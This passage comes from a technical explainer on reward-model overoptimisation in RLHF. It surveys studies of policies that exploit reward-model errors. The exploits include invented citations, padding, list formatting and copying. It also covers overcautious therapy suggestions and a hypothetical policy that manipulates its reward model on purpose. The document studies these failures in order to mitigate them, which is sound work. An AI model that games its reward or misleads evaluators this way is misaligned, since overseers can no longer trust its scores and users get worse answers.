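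Stiennon and colleagues saw the same pattern with ROUGE, which measures overlap with a reference summary. Picking the best of n samples by ROUGE score improved the summaries at first, but quality peaked sooner and at a much lower level than with the reward models. ROUGE also became less informative as policies improved. It matched raters' preferences in about 57% of comparisons between summaries from supervised policies, but in only about 50%, no better than chance, for policies trained on human feedback.

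Each point on such a curve requires a new batch of human judgements, so it is expensive to learn how the decline depends on the reward model, the data or the policy.

### Replacing the raters with a gold model

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided the expense of human raters by using a "gold" reward model instead. They chose InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model and treated its scores as the true reward.

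They sampled pairs of replies from a policy and labelled the one that the gold model scored higher as preferred. This gave them 100,000 synthetic comparisons, of which they kept 10% for testing. They used the rest to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, then optimised a policy with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy, using either best-of-n sampling or PPO. They used a KL penalty in only one set of PPO experiments. The gold model could score replies at every stage, so they could track the true reward as the policy changed.

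The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. Their results for one riddle, "What is full of holes but still holds water?", show what best-of-n was selecting:

| Samples | Answer with the highest proxy score | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A ramble about mussels and clams | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
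| 3,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

On a single prompt the gold score jumps about. Averaged over many prompts, it follows a smooth curve.

### The two curves and their peaks

Gao and colleagues measured how far a policy had moved by d, the square root of its KL divergence from the starting policy. Early gains in reward are roughly linear in d. To see why, suppose that the true rewards of the starting policy's replies follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Shifting this distribution up by Δ produces a KL divergence of Δ²/(2σ²), so the gain Δ is proportional to d.

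With logarithms to base e, these formulas fitted the gold score R:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The coefficient α determines the initial gain, and β determines the later loss. Both depend on the reward model and differ between the two methods.

The best-of-n curve has slope α − 2βd, so it peaks at d = α/(2β), where the gold score is α²/(4β). The gain falls back to zero at d = α/β, which is twice the distance and four times the KL at the peak.

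For reinforcement learning, the slope of the gold score with respect to d is α − β − β log d. Setting this to zero gives a peak at d = e^(α/β − 1), where the gold score is βd. The gain falls to zero at d = e^(α/β), which is about 2.7 times the distance and 7.4 times the KL at the peak.

If α is 1 and β is 0.25 in the best-of-n formula (invented values, for illustration), the peak is at d = 2, which is a KL of 4. Best-of-n sampling has a KL of log n − (n − 1)/n, so reaching the peak takes about 147 samples per prompt.

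| Samples per prompt | KL | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 147 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.4 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.2 | 0.66 |

Four samples give almost two-thirds of the available gain. Going from 147 samples to 60,000 takes about 400 times as much compute and loses a third of the available gain.

In the reinforcement learning formula, the position of the peak is very sensitive to β. If α is 1 and β is 0.5, the peak comes at a KL of 7.4. Reducing β to 0.4 moves it to a KL of 20.

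Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula is less well supported. They acknowledge that it probably fails near the starting policy, where its slope is infinite.

### What moves the peak

Larger reward models delayed the decline and raised the peak. In reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues could use the same α for every size of reward model, while β shrank steadily as the models grew. The extra parameters therefore had little effect on the early gains but made the reward model harder to exploit later.

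More comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000. With fewer, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Collecting more comparisons helped much more than repeating the same ones. One pass through 2,000 comparisons gave a loss of 0.686 on held-out data, where guessing gives 0.693. Four passes through the same comparisons gave 0.684, and one pass through 8,000 different comparisons gave 0.655.

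Policy size mattered less than expected. A policy with 6 billion parameters started with a higher gold score than the 1.2-billion-parameter policy and gained less from optimisation. But both reached their peak gold score at almost the same KL, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly the same. The experiment covered only these two sizes.

Reinforcement learning used a far larger KL divergence than best-of-n to achieve a similar gain, so a KL divergence that is safe for one method is a poor guide to what is safe for the other. The two methods looked more alike when Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the proxy score, though reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

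### Why the true reward falls

Selecting outputs for high reward-model scores also favours outputs that the model has overrated. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the winner's curse at an auction, where the highest bidder is likely to be someone who overestimated the item's value. This effect alone does not necessarily lower the true reward.

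Suppose a proxy score is the true reward X plus an independent error Z that averages zero. Gao and colleagues show that if both follow normal distributions, a reply's expected advantage over the average reply is

true advantage = proxy advantage × Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

If the true rewards have a variance of 1 and the errors have a variance of 0.5, a reply that scores 3 points above average has a true reward 2 points above average, on average, and one that scores 6 points above has a true reward 4 points above. The scores overstate every gain, but choosing a reply with a higher score still gives a better reply on average. The same result holds approximately for non-normal errors that stay within a very narrow range. The decline in the experiments must therefore have another cause.

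Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, give an exact condition for when average quality rises or falls under the optimal policy with a KL penalty of weight β. As β shrinks, average quality rises while proxy scores and quality have a positive covariance among the current policy's replies, and falls once that covariance becomes negative. A reward model's scores can have a positive covariance with quality on the starting policy's replies but not on those of later policies.

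The earlier example of invented citations shows this if it also includes genuine ones. In this version, the starting policy gives a plain reply 90% of the time, a reply with a genuine citation 9% of the time and a reply with an invented citation 1% of the time. The true rewards for these replies are 0, 1 and −1, but the reward model scores them 0, 1 and 2. It correctly ranks 89% of the pairs that contain two different kinds of reply.

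| β | Genuine citations | Invented citations | Average proxy reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Starting policy* | 9% | 1% | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| 1 | 20% | 6% | 0.32 | 0.14 |
| 0.5 | 32% | 26% | 0.83 | 0.06 |
| 0.25 | 14% | 84% | 1.81 | −0.70 |

At first, optimisation mostly replaces plain replies with genuine citations. Once invented citations are common, it replaces good replies with bad ones.

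Gao and colleagues discuss several ways such errors can arise, all forms of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being reliable once people make it their target. They think the decline in their experiments happened mainly because the policy moved beyond the replies used to train the proxy reward model. This is how a reward model can keep rewarding longer replies after the added length has stopped helping.

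The reward model can also give high scores to a feature that accompanies quality but does not cause it. For example, informative answers tend to be long, but adding words does not make an answer informative. Gao and colleagues expect this kind of error to behave much like random error, wasting effort without necessarily making replies worse. It would do harm if the extra words had drawbacks of their own. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) illustrates overoptimisation with a reward model that learned to score replies highly when they contained apologies.

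A capable policy might also manipulate the reward model deliberately. Gao and colleagues did not think their models could do this, and warned that their curves might not hold for models that could.

The outcome also depends on how the reward model's errors are distributed. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove that when errors are light-tailed (extreme ones are very rare), loosening the KL penalty lets the best policies reach an arbitrarily high true reward. When errors are heavy-tailed, a policy can earn an arbitrarily high proxy reward while being no better than the starting policy, because its score comes from rare but enormous errors. The reward models they tested appeared to have light-tailed errors.

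A decline in the true reward is common but not inevitable. Khalaf and colleagues list four possibilities as optimisation increases: the true reward may keep rising, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall from the start. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), calls the decline a "structural guarantee", which is too strong.

They also state a theorem that best-of-n produces at most one turning point for any bounded true reward, but this claim is too broad. Suppose replies are good if their proxy scores lie between the 50th and 90th percentiles or in the top 0.1%, and bad otherwise. Best-of-n then picks a good reply 40% of the time with one sample, 60% with four, 5% with 50 and almost always with 10,000, so there are two turning points. There is at most one if true quality changes direction no more than once as the proxy score rises.

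### Checking one reward model against another

Developers with real human comparisons have no gold model, but they can hold some of the comparisons back. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic split their comparisons in half and fitted a separate reward model to each half. They trained policies on one model's scores and used the other only to check the results.

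The two reward models' scores agreed closely until the policy had trained on about 150,000 samples. After that, the reward model used for training gave higher average scores than the one used for checking, which suggests that the policy had begun to exploit errors specific to the first model. Larger reward models were more robust than smaller ones.

The policy may still be improving when the two scores diverge, since the checking model's score may still be rising. Bai and colleagues caution that the two models may share the same errors, so agreement between the scores does not prove that the policy is improving. In one test, their reward models scored a detailed but subtly wrong account of US presidential elections well above an honest admission of ignorance. Another reward model trained on similar comparisons might well do the same.

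A policy can also be overoptimized on some prompts while still undertrained on others. Earlier in the project, many of Anthropic's policies gave the same exaggerated responses to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy whenever a user expressed displeasure. Their harmlessness scores had reached the top of the range in the comparison data, where the reward model had few examples to learn from, but their helpfulness scores were still well within the range, so no single stopping point would have suited both.

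Bai and colleagues describe a more rigorous but costlier test, in which people compare versions of the policy saved at different points in training.

### What a gold model can show about people

Researchers can use a gold model to measure how well a proxy learns from comparisons and how its mistakes change as a policy is optimised against it. Because the gold scores are the true reward by definition, they can change one factor at a time and measure the effect precisely. But the experiment leaves out any difference between what raters choose and what developers want, and Gao and colleagues call this their main limitation. Real raters may prefer replies that only appear good, and a policy can exploit that too.

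The gold model may also be wrong about unusual replies. In the riddle example, it scored the pothole above the usual answer, the sponge. If the gold and proxy models make similar mistakes, the gold score may keep rising after people would have noticed the replies getting worse. If the gold model instead undervalues good but unfamiliar replies, its score may fall when people would see no decline in quality. The KL at which a gold score peaks is therefore not a safe limit for a policy that people will use.

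*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) points out that comparing average proxy and gold scores misses disagreements about the highest-scoring replies, which have more influence on training. It therefore compares the whole distributions of scores.

Some researchers have checked automated evaluators against people, with encouraging but limited results. In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025), two authors judged 200 pairs of replies drawn from all stages of a PPO run. They agreed with each other on 78% of pairs and with GPT-5-nano on about 75%. One author preferred the policy's reply in 70% of pairs, the other in 71.5%, and GPT-5-nano in 68.5%. Because the sample combined all stages, it is impossible to tell from these figures whether agreement worsened late in training, when it matters most.

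People can also recognise replies that exploit a reward model if they know what to look for. In *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF* (2025), two experts looked for dialogue replies that missed the user's intent, repeated themselves or were too cautious. Their labels matched GPT-4's 97.5% of the time. The experts worked from a prepared description, so the result is little evidence that people would recognise new kinds of exploitation.

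### Tests with newer models and human ratings

Overoptimization still appears with more recent models and training methods. In *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), Wang, Liu and Blanchet trained a small Qwen2.5 policy on a proxy that agreed with a separate gold model on 85.7% of comparisons. Averaged over five runs, the gold reward peaked at a KL of about 27 with PPO and 39 with GRPO, while the proxy reward kept rising.

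*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* reports a larger fall in creative writing, where a policy trained with a reasoning judge peaked at a gold Elo rating of 803 and then dropped to 501. On the usual Elo scale, that gap means the gold model would prefer the policy's peak stories to its later ones about 85% of the time. A policy trained with an off-the-shelf version of the same judge finished higher, at 542.

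The gold model in that experiment matched 79% of held-out labels, which came from votes on Reddit stories. As stated in the paper, this does not show that its judgments match people's judgments of stories written by an optimised policy. A limited follow-up with a different judge was inconclusive overall.

In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) studied how the peak depends on the number of comparisons, a question Gao and colleagues had left open. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters, and their proxies were Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and used best-of-n with up to 8,192 samples.

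The highest gold reward grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If the relationship were exact, using 500 times as many comparisons (300,000 instead of 600) would raise the peak gain by only 40%. For the smallest proxy, this formula explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 99.0% for a plain logarithm and 57.1% for direct proportion to the data. The curve was smooth from 600 comparisons upwards, which suggests that the earlier threshold of 2,000 was specific to the older models.

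Aouad and colleagues also derive a limit from a simplified model in which true rewards follow a normal distribution. With M comparisons, a KL of K and a fraction p of all replies relevant to a given prompt, the gain is at most

σ√(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

At first the limit depends on how far the policy moves. Beyond a certain distance it depends only on the data, so moving further brings no more benefit and may do harm. That distance grows with the logarithm of the number of relevant comparisons. Aouad and colleagues found the same pattern when random noise reversed a third of the labels, but they did not test it with human preferences or by training a policy.

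Choi and colleagues used several human ratings of each summary, translation or story to estimate how quality would change if selection favoured items with higher proxy scores. For small changes, they derived a gain of A√K + BK, where K is the KL divergence. This has the same form as the best-of-n curve that Gao and colleagues found by experiment, with A in place of α and −B in place of β. A depends on how closely proxy scores track human ratings, and a negative B means the gains are slowing.

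Estimates of A and B from 30% of the items predicted the gains on the rest better than estimates of A alone. Choi and colleagues trained a policy with DPO, which achieved about half the gain of the idealised calculation, as scored by a reward model. But they tested only up to a KL of 0.10, less than the 0.19 from picking the better of two samples. None of their curves extends far enough to show whether human ratings would decline as the gold models' scores did.

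## Keeping a reward model reliable while the policy changes

When a policy's replies have moved away from those its reward model learned from, developers can pay raters to compare the new replies. Between rounds of rating, they can try to learn more from the old comparisons, limit how far the policy moves, or score unfamiliar replies more cautiously.

### How often raters must compare new replies

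Christiano and colleagues trained a *Pong* agent using only labels collected at the start of training, and it sometimes learned to avoid losing points without trying to score. A program generated the labels from the game's real score, so mistakes by raters cannot explain the failure.

In their main experiments, they kept collecting labels, but at a rate inversely proportional to the number of steps the agent had taken. Each doubling of the run therefore used about the same number of labels. If they collected 500 labels between steps 1 million and 2 million, they would collect about 500 more between steps 2 million and 4 million.

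How much fresh labels help depends on the language task. Ziegler and colleagues compared online collection, in which raters kept judging the current policy's replies, with offline collection, in which they judged only the starting policy's. In each comparison, both methods used the same number of labels.

| Task | Labels | Raters preferred the online policy |
|---|---|---|
| Positive sentiment | 5,000 | 50% |
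| Vivid description | 5,000 | 52% |
| Summaries of Reddit posts | 60,000 | 64% |
| Summaries of news articles | 60,000 | 65% |

The style tasks may not have needed fresh labels because a reward model can learn a simple target from little data. The researchers also held those policies to a KL divergence of 6 or 10 from the original model. On Reddit posts, the offline policy's summaries were often inaccurate. But the size of the benefit from fresh labels is uncertain because training runs varied a lot. In the same evaluation, raters preferred a Reddit policy trained on 30,000 labels to one trained on 60,000 in 60% of cases, and this preference is probably noise.

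Fresh labels don't correct the raters' mistakes. The online summarisation policies copied whole sentences 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% for news articles. Ziegler and colleagues had told raters to penalise inaccuracy but hadn't mentioned copying, and some raters may have looked for copied sentences as a quick way to check accuracy. Continuous labelling made quality control harder, so the researchers didn't catch the problem in time.

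Online collection also joined labelling, reward modelling and policy training into one system, and a bug in any part could break the whole run. Ziegler and colleagues therefore recommended collecting comparisons in batches between periods of policy training.

Bai and colleagues did roughly this at Anthropic in 2022, updating their reward models and policies about once a week. Raters compared replies from the best current policies, and the researchers mixed these comparisons with the old ones before training new reward models. They wanted more examples of high-scoring replies, where their reward models had been least reliable. To check that the improvement didn't come only from having more data, they also tested policies trained with equal numbers of comparisons. Raters preferred the policy whose data included later rounds.

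### What repeated rounds achieve

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi tested four rounds of labelling and training. In each round, a 7-billion-parameter gold model labelled pairs of replies to 1,000 instructions in place of human raters. The researchers then trained a 70-million-parameter reward model on the labels and a 410-million-parameter policy on the reward model's scores. They ran nearly every experiment with eight random seeds.

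After a single round, the policy's gold score fell below zero once its KL divergence passed about 200. In the fourth round, the score stayed positive even at high KL when the policy started again from the supervised model, however the researchers combined the comparisons.

The policy did much better with new comparisons, even when the reward model was fitted only to the latest round's and so had no more data than in the first round. Pooling the comparisons from all rounds worked best, especially at a KL between 50 and 200, but fitting the reward model then takes more compute every round. Sampling from all rounds to keep the dataset the same size was only slightly better than using the latest comparisons alone.

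The policy's starting point also mattered, and restarting each round from the supervised model was the most reliable approach. Policies that continued from the previous round overoptimised again in the second round and did not recover, and their average gold score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. Long training had made their replies less varied, which leaves reinforcement learning fewer alternatives to reward. Starting from a blend of earlier policies' weights led to steady improvement on average but did not fix the worst runs.

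Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth. The experiment used very small models and simulated raters, so developers of large models can't assume that three rounds will be enough. It better supports two practical choices, keeping the old comparisons and not building on a policy that has already gone wrong.

### Reweighting old comparisons

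Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, try to keep the reward model accurate as the policy changes, without collecting new labels. They start from the fact that a reward model of limited capacity can't be accurate on all replies. Ordinary training makes it as accurate as possible on the starting policy's replies, so even unlimited comparisons of those replies would not produce the best model for a later policy.

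Their method refits the reward model to be accurate on the replies the current policy is likely to produce. It gives each old comparison of replies A and B a weight:

weight = (π(A) / π_start(A)) × (π(B) / π_start(B))

Here π is the current policy and π_start is the policy that generated the replies in the old comparisons. With these weights, the expected loss on the old comparisons equals the expected loss on new comparisons of the current policy's replies.

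Suppose raters compared 10,000 pairs of replies from a policy that invented citations 1% of the time, and the current policy invents them 50% of the time.

| Invented citations in the pair | Expected number of pairs | Weight per pair | Share of total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9,801 | 0.26 | 25% |
| One | 198 | 25 | 50% |
| Two | 1 | 2,500 | 25% |

The 198 pairs that show how raters judge invented citations now make up half the total weight instead of 2%, so they have a much larger effect on the fit. But one pair accounts for a quarter of the total, so a mistake in its label could distort the reward model.

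The probability ratios for whole replies can be far more extreme, so Ackermann and colleagues flattened the weights. They used a version of the ratio that cannot exceed 10, then raised it to the power 0.001. This capped each comparison's weight at about 1.002. A pair that had become e^100 times less probable would still have a weight of about 0.9.

They refitted the reward model after every 100,000 training samples. They also moved the KL penalty's reference point to the latest policy, because the new reward model should be most accurate near that policy. In tests on summarising Reddit posts with a 1-billion-parameter policy, a gold model preferred the policy's summaries to the reference summaries 73.6% of the time, compared with 62.9% for ordinary PPO, averaged over three runs. Gains on chatbot tasks were smaller, for example from 66.1% to 69.5% for a Qwen 2.5 policy. Training took 19% longer.

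A further test, with one run per method, suggests that reweighting was not the main cause:

| Method | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 59.6% |
| PPO with a moving KL reference point | 67.5% |
| Full method, two stages | 68.6% |
| Full method, three stages | 71.7% |

Moving only the reference point produced most of the two-stage gain. Weakening the ordinary KL penalty did not match the full method. Strengthening the reweighting by raising the exponent from 0.001 to 0.03 lowered the win rate from 74.3% to 72.2% in another set of single runs.

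Even ideal weights can't make up for missing judgements. If none of the 10,000 pairs had included an invented citation, no reweighting could have trained the reward model to predict how raters judge invented citations.

### Using the policy's internal states

In *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, Huang, Xia and colleagues also give the reward model the policy's hidden states, which are lists of numbers that each layer of a language model produces as it processes text. They found that hidden states in the policy's deeper layers were more alike for replies with the same preference label than for replies with different labels, so they expected them to help a reward model judge replies.

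One method saves the hidden states from the policy's last layer when the policy generates a reply. A small added module extracts information from them and combines it with the reward model's representation of the reply. At first the score depends entirely on the reward model's representation, but the policy's hidden states gain influence during training. After each policy update, the method retrains only the added module and the final scoring layer, so retraining takes little compute.

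These updates use no new human labels. For each prompt, the method treats the reply with the highest score as preferred and the one with the lowest score as rejected. It also widens the gaps between scores, because late in training, replies to the same prompt tend to become more alike and receive nearly identical scores.

The method raised win rates by 5.2 to 8.0 percentage points on AlpacaEval 2, an automated test of chatbot replies, and by 6.3 points on summarisation. However, the labels it creates can reinforce an existing error. If the reward model gives its highest score to a reply with an invented citation, the next update treats that reply as preferred and raises its score further.

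The paper also proves an upper bound on the reward model's error. The bound has one term for how far the policy has moved from earlier replies and another for the remaining error. Adding the hidden states shrinks only the second term, so the proof gives no reason to think the method removes the need for raters when the policy starts doing something new.

### The limits of the KL penalty

The KL penalty is the most common way to limit overoptimization between rounds of labelling. Gao and colleagues found that it raised a policy's proxy score at a given KL divergence from the initial policy, but did not measurably raise the gold score. The penalty made the policy stop moving away from its starting point sooner, much like ending training early. The researchers cautioned that this result might depend on their training settings.

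Stopping early can still be useful. Ackermann and colleagues got a higher gold score from PPO by tuning the strength of the KL penalty. But the penalty measures how far a policy moves, regardless of whether the change is good. For example, if one kind of reply rises from 1% to 20% of all replies and the relative frequencies of the others stay the same, the KL divergence is 0.43, whether the more frequent replies contain genuine citations or invented ones.

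### Rare replies with enormous scores

A reward model's errors are heavy-tailed if the probability of an error falls more slowly than any exponential as the error gets larger. With such errors, which Kwa and colleagues studied, a policy can get a very high score while staying close to the policy it started from.

For example, suppose a reply from the starting policy scores above t with probability 1/t³, and that replies with very high scores are really no better than average. If the policy changes so that its replies score above t with probability 10/t, those replies contribute at least t × 10/t = 10 points to its average score. The table compares the KL this change requires with the KL required under a light-tailed reward model, whose scores exceed t with probability e^(−t).

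| Threshold t | New share of replies above t | KL, heavy tail | KL, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.02 | 10.0 |

With the heavy tail, the same 10-point gain requires less and less KL as the threshold rises. In the last row, the policy behaves as before in about 999 of 1,000 replies, and the reward model wildly overrates the remaining one. The average proxy reward is much higher than at the start, but the true reward is no better. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart".

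The proof shows that such policies exist, but not that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think the reward and the KL would more likely both keep growing, in which case the true reward might rise too.

Scores for 16,000 texts written by a Llama model roughly followed a normal distribution, which is part of the researchers' evidence that the reward models they tested have light tails. They then searched for text that Starling 7B, one of the reward models, would score very highly. A policy that produced the highest-scoring text from this search 1% of the time would have raised its average score by less than 0.03 points, at a KL divergence of about 13. However, the search covered only a tiny part of all possible texts.

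Light tails rule out the easy score gains in the table, but they don't guarantee that a higher score means a better reply. The guarantee Kwa and colleagues prove also requires errors to be independent of true quality. Suppose the reward model makes large errors on replies within one standard deviation of average quality and scores all others correctly. Selecting for ever higher scores then mostly picks overrated replies from this middle range, so average quality never gets much more than one standard deviation above where it started. Kwa and colleagues think a dependence of this general kind explains why Gao and colleagues saw the gold score fall even though reward models appear to be light-tailed.

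A different measure of distance can change the result. The chi-squared divergence averages the squared value of π(y|x)/π_start(y|x) − 1 over the starting policy's replies, so it penalises a huge increase in a rare reply much more than KL does. It also limits how much the average score can rise:

rise in average score ≤ √(chi-squared divergence × variance of the starting scores)

In the heavy-tailed example, the scores have finite variance, and the divergence needed to gain the 10 points grows from about 10,000 at a threshold of 100 to about 1 million at a threshold of 10,000. A chi-squared penalty would therefore block the exploit. But if scores exceeded t with probability 1/t^1.5, their variance would be infinite and the limit would disappear. The divergence needed would then fall to about 1 at a threshold of 10,000 and 0.1 at 1 million.

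A simpler fix is to cap the reward. If no reply can score above 5, a policy that gives a top-scoring reply once in a thousand times adds hardly anything to its average. Kwa and colleagues warn that a cap can do harm when extreme outcomes matter. A stock-trading agent with capped rewards, for instance, would have no reason to distinguish a large loss from a ruinous one.

### Ensembles and pessimistic scores

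An ensemble scores each reply with several reward models. If the models make different mistakes, their disagreement can reveal a reply that one of them has overrated. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), Coste, Anwar and colleagues tested three ways to combine the scores: taking their average, taking the lowest, and subtracting a multiple of their variance from the average. The last two are pessimistic because disagreement lowers the combined score.

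In this example, five reward models judge three replies, and the last column subtracts half the variance:

| Reply | Five scores | Average | Lowest | Average minus half the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound answer | 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Overrated by one model | 4, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.8 | 0 | −0.48 |
| Overrated by all five | 2, 2.2, 1.8, 2, 2 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.99 |

Averaging reduces the single model's error but still ranks the second reply above the sound answer. Both pessimistic scores rank the second reply below the sound answer. None of the three methods helps with the third reply.

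Coste and colleagues used gold labels and, in some experiments, reversed a quarter of them to imitate disagreement among raters. Each ensemble had five reward models trained on the same comparisons but with different random starting weights and data order. In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 samples, the pessimistic ensembles showed no overoptimisation. With the reversed labels, averaging still led to overoptimisation, although all three methods achieved final gold scores up to about 75% higher than the typical single reward model's.

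Overoptimisation was harder to prevent with PPO. Without a KL penalty, the pessimistic ensembles reduced it but didn't eliminate it. Adding a small penalty of 0.01 prevented it with no notable loss in performance. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2, which limited how much the policy could improve. The ensemble lowers the reward mainly for replies on which its models disagree, so the policy can still move towards replies that all of them score highly.

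Using the lowest score in an ensemble as a pessimistic estimate requires the reward models to share a zero point, which Bradley-Terry fitting does not provide. If one model scores every reply 10 points lower than the others do, its score will always be the lowest, and the ensemble will behave like a single reward model. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, dealt with this by adding a term to the loss that pulls the sum of each pair's scores towards zero.

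### Errors that every reward model shares

Eisenstein and colleagues, who used human comparisons for two of their three tasks, were less optimistic about ensembles. They trained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes, with different random seeds, and made five reward models from each one. They then compared finetune ensembles, in which all five reward models start from the same pretrained language model, with pretrain ensembles, in which each starts from a different one.

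All 25 reward models for a given task and size had nearly the same accuracy on held-out comparisons. But when two reward models from different pretrained models each picked the best of 16 replies, they chose different ones more than half the time. Reward models built on the same pretrained model tended to overrate the same replies. Anthropic checked one reward model against another, but both came from base models with the same pretraining data. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that the check may therefore have understated how much the policy was exploiting errors.

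In best-of-n sampling on summaries of Reddit posts, a larger reward model preferred the selected summaries to the supervised policy's this often:

| Reward used to choose the summary | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Single reward model, on average | 85.3% |
| Finetune ensemble | 87.3% |
| Pretrain ensemble | 90% |

Under reinforcement learning, pretrain ensembles were again the most robust, but policies still exploited them. The researchers tracked several habits during training:

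- Answers in list form rose from about 8% in the helpfulness data to about 50%.
- Reddit summaries doubled in length and copied longer stretches of the post.
- News summaries trained for factual accuracy became shorter and left out numbers, which gave them fewer chances to be wrong.

Every reward model in the ensemble rewarded these habits, so there was no disagreement to penalise. The human comparisons contained only a slight preference for longer summaries, and list-form answers were about equally common among preferred and rejected replies. The policy came to produce replies very different from those examples, and all the reward models made the same error on them. Coste and colleagues may have had better results partly because their labels came from a gold model, which is easier for other models to imitate than people are.

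*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves a version of this result. As an ensemble grows, the policy trained on its average score converges to the best policy for the average reward model. This is the right policy if that average is unbiased, but otherwise adding reward models only brings the policy closer to the wrong one. For example, suppose each reward model overrates invented citations by 2 points and also has an independent error with a standard deviation of 1 point. Averaging 100 reward models cuts the standard deviation to 0.1, but the average still overrates invented citations by about 2 points.

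Shared errors also make it harder to tell which replies raters should judge. Christiano and colleagues asked people to compare the clips on which the predictions of three reward models varied most. In some tasks, this worked worse than choosing clips at random. If the policy's replies exploit an error that all the reward models share, the models won't disagree about them, so this method won't prioritize those replies for rating. Developers should therefore also send raters a random sample of the current policy's replies.

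### Constraints and worst-case regret

Another option is to stop rewarding a policy for raising a score beyond the range in which the score is informative. This is useful when training combines several reward models, because each may become unreliable at a different point, as happened with harmlessness and helpfulness at Anthropic.

*Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues, 2024) sets a target for each score and adjusts the scores' weights during training. Once a score reaches its target, its weight falls, so the policy has less to gain from raising that score further. Developers still need some measure of true quality to find the right targets, and they have to set the targets together because raising one score often changes another.

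Wang, Liu and Blanchet's 2026 proposal, distributionally robust regret optimisation, tries to avoid the excessive caution of worst-case scores. It considers a range of plausible rewards and minimises the policy's largest possible regret, which is how far it falls short of the best policy for the same reward. A simplified example with three replies, each of whose true rewards could lie anywhere in its range, shows the difference:

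| Reply | Plausible true reward | Worst-case reward | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| More detailed | 0.4 to 2 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Invented citation | −1 to 1 | −1 | 3 |

Choosing by worst-case reward selects the plain reply, although the detailed one can be at most slightly worse and may be much better. Minimising regret selects the detailed reply and still avoids the invented citation. But this result depends on the range of plausible rewards. If the invented citation scored higher than the other two replies under every plausible reward, minimising regret would select it too, and only new human judgements could correct the mistake.

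## How a reward model scores one reply in a conversation

In a chat, the prompt for a reply is everything that came before it, including the assistant's own earlier replies. Developers usually join this whole history to a candidate reply, and the reward model returns one number for that reply. The reward model and the loss are usually the same as for a single-message prompt.

### What the reward model reads and what it scores

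Suppose a user asks for a cake recipe and mentions a nut allergy, then asks for larger quantities, then asks for a topping. The policy might suggest toasted almonds or candied lemon peel. To score the almond reply, the reward model receives this input:

| Part of the input | Content | Role |
|---|---|---|
| First user message | Asks for a cake recipe, mentions a nut allergy | Read only |
| First reply | Gives a recipe for lemon cake | Read only |
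| Second user message | Asks for enough to feed 20 people | Read only |
| Second reply | Gives larger quantities | Read only |
| Third user message | Asks for a topping | Read only |
| Candidate reply | Suggests toasted almonds | Scored |
| End marker | A special token | Position where the model outputs the score |

Only the sixth row changes for the lemon-peel reply. Bai and colleagues at Anthropic used this format in 2022. They trained the reward model to judge only the final reply, but gave it the full conversation, so the score could depend on an allergy mentioned three messages earlier.

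A reward model gives a candidate reply y the score r(x,y), where x is the conversation history, just as it does for a single message. Raters compare only replies to the same history, so a reward model can't learn from their choices whether a conversation is going well.

Reward model scores vary with the prompt. *Poolwise* (2026) split 356 single-turn prompts into a shorter and a longer half and found that all 17 released reward models it tested scored replies to the longer prompts lower on average, by up to 0.39 standard deviations.

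The conversation history affects how two replies should be ranked, because the same reply can be right in one conversation and wrong in another. For example, detailed instructions are appropriate for baking a cake but not for robbing a bank. Bai and colleagues found that reward models trained mainly on helpfulness comparisons did much worse than chance on harmlessness comparisons, and vice versa. Reward models trained on a mixture could learn both.

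### How Anthropic collected comparisons turn by turn

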